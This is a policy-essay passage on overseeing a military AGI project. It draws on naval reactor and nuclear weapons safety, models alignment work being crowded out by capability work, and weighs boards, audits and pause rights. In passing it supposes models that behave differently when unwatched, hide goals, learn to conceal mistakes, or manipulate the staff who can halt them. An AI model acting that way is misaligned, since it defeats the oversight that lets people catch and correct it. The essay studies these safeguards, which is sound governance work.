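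Faults are easier to detect in a reactor than in a bomb. Sailors constantly measure temperature, pressure and water chemistry, and a bad reading usually appears well before anyone is in danger. An unsafe bomb can sit in a bunker for 20 years and look exactly like a safe one. A misaligned model would be more like the bomb, since it might work well until it encountered an unusual situation.

Finally, physicists understood how reactors work before Rickover built one for a ship. That knowledge was essential but not enough for safety, and good organization evidently made a large difference too. In the same month as the Goldsboro accident, three men died at a small Army reactor in Idaho after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand, because the design allowed one rod to cause a disaster. The Soviet navy knew the same physics and had capable engineers, but it still had several serious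 reactor accidents, including an explosion during refueling in 1985 that killed ten people.

### What Congress could copy

Congress could give an AGI project a director of safety modeled on the head of Naval Reactors. The director would serve eight years, report to the secretaries of defense and energy, and be removed early only if both secretaries agreed. This would provide more continuity than the Pentagon's AI office, which has had rapid turnover. The law could require the director's consent before each large training run and before anyone used the finished model. Because the requirement would be in a statute, Michael's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

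Congress could also adopt the Drell panel's ideas by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed and creating a Red Team whose members have no stake in the model and do not report to anyone who uses it. The director would need to control the qualifications of the people who run the model, much as Naval Reactors controls the training of its crews. These measures require no advances in alignment research. Congress could add specific safeguards for the model, such as limits on what it can access, to the director's duties.

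These protections have limits. A President who wanted to remove the director could press both secretaries to agree, and how quickly civilian agencies dropped Claude in 2026 suggests that the secretaries might. A long term would also protect a director who was stubbornly wrong. Rickover's preference for one kind of reactor did little harm because that kind worked. But an alignment director equally committed to one testing method might spend eight years certifying models without detecting the main danger, because the method missed it.

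The naval reactor safety practices that are harder for an AGI project to copy depend on knowledge. Naval examiners know what a properly run reactor looks like, so they can fail a crew and explain exactly why. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to measure a model's goals. Rickover could also improve safety by refusing to change a design that worked, whereas an AGI project aims to build models more capable than any before, and each one may fail in a new way.

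AI researchers also have no good equivalent of the weak link. Sandia's engineers knew that heat would destroy the capacitor before it destroyed the switches. Nobody can yet build a model with a part that reliably stops working once the model begins to pursue the wrong goal. Operators can cut the power or disconnect the network, but unlike Sandia's device, these measures depend on someone first noticing that something is wrong.

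A veto would still be useful without this knowledge, because a director could act on a suspicion that Peurifoy could only report. But the director would have to decide on very incomplete evidence. If the law demanded proof of safety that no researcher could supply, the director would have to block every model, and Congress or the President would probably soon take the veto away. Congress would need to say what evidence was good enough for each step, and revise that standard as researchers learned more.

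## Whether capability demands would crowd out alignment work

A safety director with a veto would still depend on alignment researchers to find out what was wrong with a model. Those researchers need time, money, skilled colleagues and computing power, and capability work crowds out alignment work when it takes these resources. People who expect this to happen under military ownership argue that commanders ask for more capable models because they can see the benefits. Progress on alignment is hard to measure, so hardly anyone outside the project would notice if it slowed. Both kinds of work need the same researchers and chips, so a project that does more of one will usually do less of the other.

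Capability demands could crowd out alignment work even if everyone at the Pentagon sincerely supported it. For example, a project could start with a large alignment team and lose most of it during a crisis.

### Two tasks and one staff

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is a well-known economic analysis of this problem. It covers workers who divide their effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for the measurable task gets more of it done, partly at the expense of the other tasks. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get higher scores and less curious students. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Such side effects can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure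 output well and its workers respond strongly to bonuses.

A small version of their reasoning fits in a few lines of algebra. Suppose a project director chooses how much effort to put into capability, c, and alignment, a. The director's superiors reward capability at a rate p and alignment at a rate q, with money, promotion or simply fewer angry calls. The total reward is p·c + q·a, and the effort costs

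(c² + a² + 2k·c·a) / 2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work is harder than the one before. k measures how much the two tasks compete for the same people and machines. If k is 0, they don't compete, and if k is 1, every hour or chip used for one task is lost to the other.

The director adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earned. This happens when p = c + k·a and q = a + k·c, and solving the two equations gives

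a = (q − k·p) / (1 − k²)

Because p has a minus sign in front of it, a bigger reward for capability reduces alignment work whenever the tasks compete. In the table, q and k stay at 0.5 while p rises. The last two columns add a minimum alignment effort of 0.3.

| Reward for capability (p) | Capability effort | Alignment effort | Capability effort with the minimum | Alignment effort with the minimum |
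|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p, q or k in an AI project. The reward for alignment is the same in every row, so the director's superiors could truthfully say that their support for it had never changed. Yet alignment effort falls from 0.33 to 0.07 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it reaches zero when p is 1.

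A bigger budget would increase alignment work without increasing its share of the effort. If extra money and chips halved the cost of effort on both tasks, the director would do twice as much of each, but at p = 0.9 capability would still get 13 times as much effort as alignment. The $46 billion the Pentagon has requested for computing could pay for a great deal of alignment research and still leave that research far behind the models it was supposed to check.

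The protected minimum works much better. At p = 0.9, it reduces the project's capability work by about a seventh and leaves more than four times as much alignment work, and further increases in p no longer reduce alignment work. But they give the director more reason to break the rule. With these numbers, the director would gain about five times as much from breaking it at p = 1.5 as at p = 0.9. The minimum would therefore need an enforcer whom neither the director nor the commanders could overrule, and the enforcer's job would be hardest in a crisis.

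Congress could also try to lower p by not judging the director on frequent capability gains, much like paying a fixed wage. That would be unusual in a department whose 2026 AI strategy ranks projects by speed and impact. Alternatively, giving alignment its own manager and chips would lower k, although the two managers would still compete to hire the same people.

### Which alignment work commanders would pay for

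The algebra is too pessimistic about the armed forces because it represents alignment as a single task with a modest, fixed reward. Reliability has military value. A commander wants a model that follows orders precisely, indicates when its answers are uncertain, and keeps working when an enemy tries to fool it. Some alignment work has also made models more useful. The best-known example is training from human feedback, which turned text-prediction programs into chatbots that follow instructions. When two tasks help each other, k is negative and a bigger reward for capability increases alignment work. With k at −0.5, raising the capability reward p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases alignment work a from 1 to about 1.27.

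Commanders would probably pay to fix faults that show up in ordinary use before they leave their posts. If Tidewatch misses a smuggler because somebody jammed its radar feed, the watch officer will hear about it and complain. DARPA's programs on trustworthy AI mostly deal with faults like this one.

Commanders have much less reason to pay for a study of whether Tidewatch reports differently when it infers that nobody is checking, for tools to find hidden goals inside a network, or for a deliberately misaligned model to test those tools on. The most valuable result of such research may be a reason to wait. If the researchers find nothing, a commander can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the tools are poor.

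Fixing visible faults can make hidden ones worse. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behavior can reinforce it. A team under orders to stop Tidewatch from making embarrassing mistakes might accidentally train it to conceal them. The project would then report more spending on alignment even though the model had become less trustworthy. A director could also meet a protected minimum for alignment entirely through reliability work that commanders wanted anyway, so Congress would have to reserve part of the minimum for faults that ordinary users don't see.

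The example probably goes too far in letting alignment work fall to zero. It assumes that every unit of alignment effort earns the same reward, but the first few tests of a new model catch the most glaring faults, and a real director would be unlikely to cancel those. It also assumes that the director cares only about rewards from superiors. Many AI researchers care about alignment for its own sake, and a director who needed them for capability work might keep an alignment team so that they don't leave.

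The nuclear records show a similar division between reactor faults, which Navy crews could monitor, and bomb faults, which nobody could see from the outside.

### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's delay

Private laboratories face the same problem, but the pressure comes from customers, investors and rivals instead of commanders. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had set a protected minimum for alignment work, but no outsider could enforce it.

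In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and argues that companies must slow capability work so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. On November 30, 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to better secure the weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

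According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. This directly raises a and lowers c in the algebra, so it is better evidence against crowding out than the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time. He says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

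*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei describes the six-week pause as a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a median estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Much of the progress comes from the company's other research, which continues during the pause.

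Both views can be right, because a company can give up a good deal of its lead without making the world much safer. The forecasters also estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much alignment researchers would learn before then. The researchers might learn something important or very little in six weeks with another 100 colleagues.

Anthropic's smaller promise may matter more. It has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on new capabilities. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would, by Lifland's estimates, delay the first by about two months and the second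 by three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasting group's own simulation to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that the delays fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

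A company under commercial pressure might still do this to attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread for this reason. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In effect, competition for staff raises q.

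Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. He announced the delay less than two weeks after his company's stock market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), when a reputation for responsibility was especially useful. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company is losing some of its old allies in the safety movement now that it is worth $1 trillion. But researchers who care about alignment do have several employers to choose from, and every laboratory wants to hire them.

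A Pentagon project could not rely on this in the same way if it had absorbed the American companies. Dissatisfied researchers would have no comparable American employer to go to, and secrecy rules would limit what they could say about why they left. One potential advantage of a Pentagon project is that Congress could put a minimum for alignment research into the law that created it, whereas Anthropic chose its delay and can reverse it at any time.

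### One project or several

Rivalry between companies is the strongest argument for merging them. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, the main effect may be to give OpenAI the lead. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American developer would overtake it. She notes that the version of Anthropic's safety policy she cites allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead.

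Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful treatment of the question, although the research group calls it a rough note. It says a single project would reduce racing among Western developers but questions whether the benefit would be large. Teams inside the project might race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

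The effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. Combining every company's chips could speed American development and lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time to stop and fix a problem. But bureaucracy and a shortage of competing ideas could slow the project. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights, or interfering with the supply of chips, for example by blockading Taiwan.

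Forethought also thinks pausing might be harder for a single project. If the government justified the merger as a way to beat China, officials could hardly stop at the critical moment without seeming to abandon the project's purpose, even if the US was comfortably ahead. At the Pentagon, a merger could replace the pressure from American rivals with more mission pressure, so p might not fall at all.

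Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing AGI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would be closer to the government and would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. This matters for crowding out too, because outside experts are the most likely to notice that an alignment team has shrunk. Forethought stresses its uncertainty and says nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

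Other comparisons don't clearly favor either side. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both for an American national project and for lightly regulated companies. They think the national project could impose safeguards centrally but expect it to start an arms race. Their rejection of both is unsurprising, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership of companies and allied governments, which he thinks could be safer than a project led by big technology companies or by one state. Allies might resist an American commander's demands, though they might also add their own.

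### Seven safety features under a military owner

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a centralized government AGI project safer, though she takes no position on whether the government should pursue one. Her proposal is not specific to the Pentagon, and some of the features would fit there much better than others.

| Feature | What it would add | Prospects under the Pentagon |
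|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular and emergency reports on dangerous abilities, and a formal way to dissent | Good for reports, weaker for dissent |
| Pause protocols | Power for any staff member to halt training, and checkpoints between stages | Good for short halts; long ones depend on the board |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts who can legally refuse permission | Poor without a statute, uncertain with one |
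| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors of the safety work, and a separate team that estimates the risk | Fair, if the auditors are independent of the Secretary |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rivals, and plans for crises | Very good, but it could add to mission pressure |
| Verification project | Ways to check that countries obey an agreement to limit AI | Good at an Energy Department laboratory |
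| Automated research plan | Limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research | Poor |

The department would probably handle urgent reports well. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

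Dissent is more difficult. She would let a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, settle technical objections, and let someone else present them so the dissenter could stay anonymous. But colleagues on a small alignment team could easily guess who had complained. Federal law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but a researcher with ambiguous test results could hardly prove one. She suggests that Congress instead protect anyone who reasonably believes speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

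A geopolitics division would be popular in the Pentagon. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it strictly separate from the people building AGI, so that the builders can't exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. If the Pentagon owned the project, both groups would answer to the same Secretary. The verification project would be safer from interference because Hastings-Woodhouse would put it in one of the Energy Department's laboratories, perhaps Sandia, where the staff could work with less strict clearances.

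She considers having a special inspector general do the audits, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, because ordinary government auditors lack the technical knowledge. Congress would need to define the job carefully, because the defense secretary can already block some investigations by the department's own inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must be told.

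The automated research plan would be the least welcome feature. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much the project's own models may speed up its research, since work that went 30 times faster could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Commanders would correctly see this as a limit on the project's speed. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a mild version, a 14-day wait, but it is difficult to imagine a Secretary who wanted each new model within 30 days doing the same.

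Her pause protocols have a better chance than they might seem to. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once by telling a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and the risk team, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets anyone on an assembly line stop production, and anyone on a military firing range can call a cease-fire. Soldiers accept this rule because the danger is easy to understand and shooting usually resumes within minutes.

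A three-month halt over an ambiguous test result would be a different matter. Hastings-Woodhouse requires approval from increasingly senior people to extend a pause, but she also requires the technical team to show the board that training is safe before it resumes. An impatient project director would cite the first rule to argue that training should restart unless somebody senior objected. Congress would have to state plainly that training stays off until the board agrees that it is safe. Because a spy could use the right to halt a run for sabotage, security officers might also want to replace it with a right to request a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse considers that alternative but worries that it might be too slow.

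Much therefore depends on the board. Its members would be mostly civilian experts on catastrophic AI risks, and Congress would give them the legal power to refuse a large new training run or the use of a new model in research. The most important decisions would need more than a simple majority. If the board had five members and required two-thirds of the votes, any two members could block such a decision.

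There is no close precedent for giving such a board authority over the military. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but can reject, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions are binding, but neither has binding power over a military program. Formal independence also may not protect the board's members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. A President who wanted a training run to continue could try to replace skeptical members, although the Senate would have to confirm their successors, which would make the attempt slow and public.

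The board's jurisdiction would cause arguments too. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to others, but admits that the line between them isn't sharp. A Secretary of Defense could say that giving a model to Indo-Pacific Command was a military decision outside the board's jurisdiction. But the command would probably need to connect the model to its networks, and Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints include any expansion of a model's access. Congress could settle this by naming delivery to a military command as a checkpoint.

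A board that followed her standard strictly might not last, even if it were secure, just as a safety director who demanded impossible proof might not. She thinks the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a watertight case for it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. She would let the board approve some internal uses of a model and refuse others, which could make the pauses easier for commanders to accept. For example, the board might let the alignment team study a new model on an isolated network but forbid the project to use it to build the next one.
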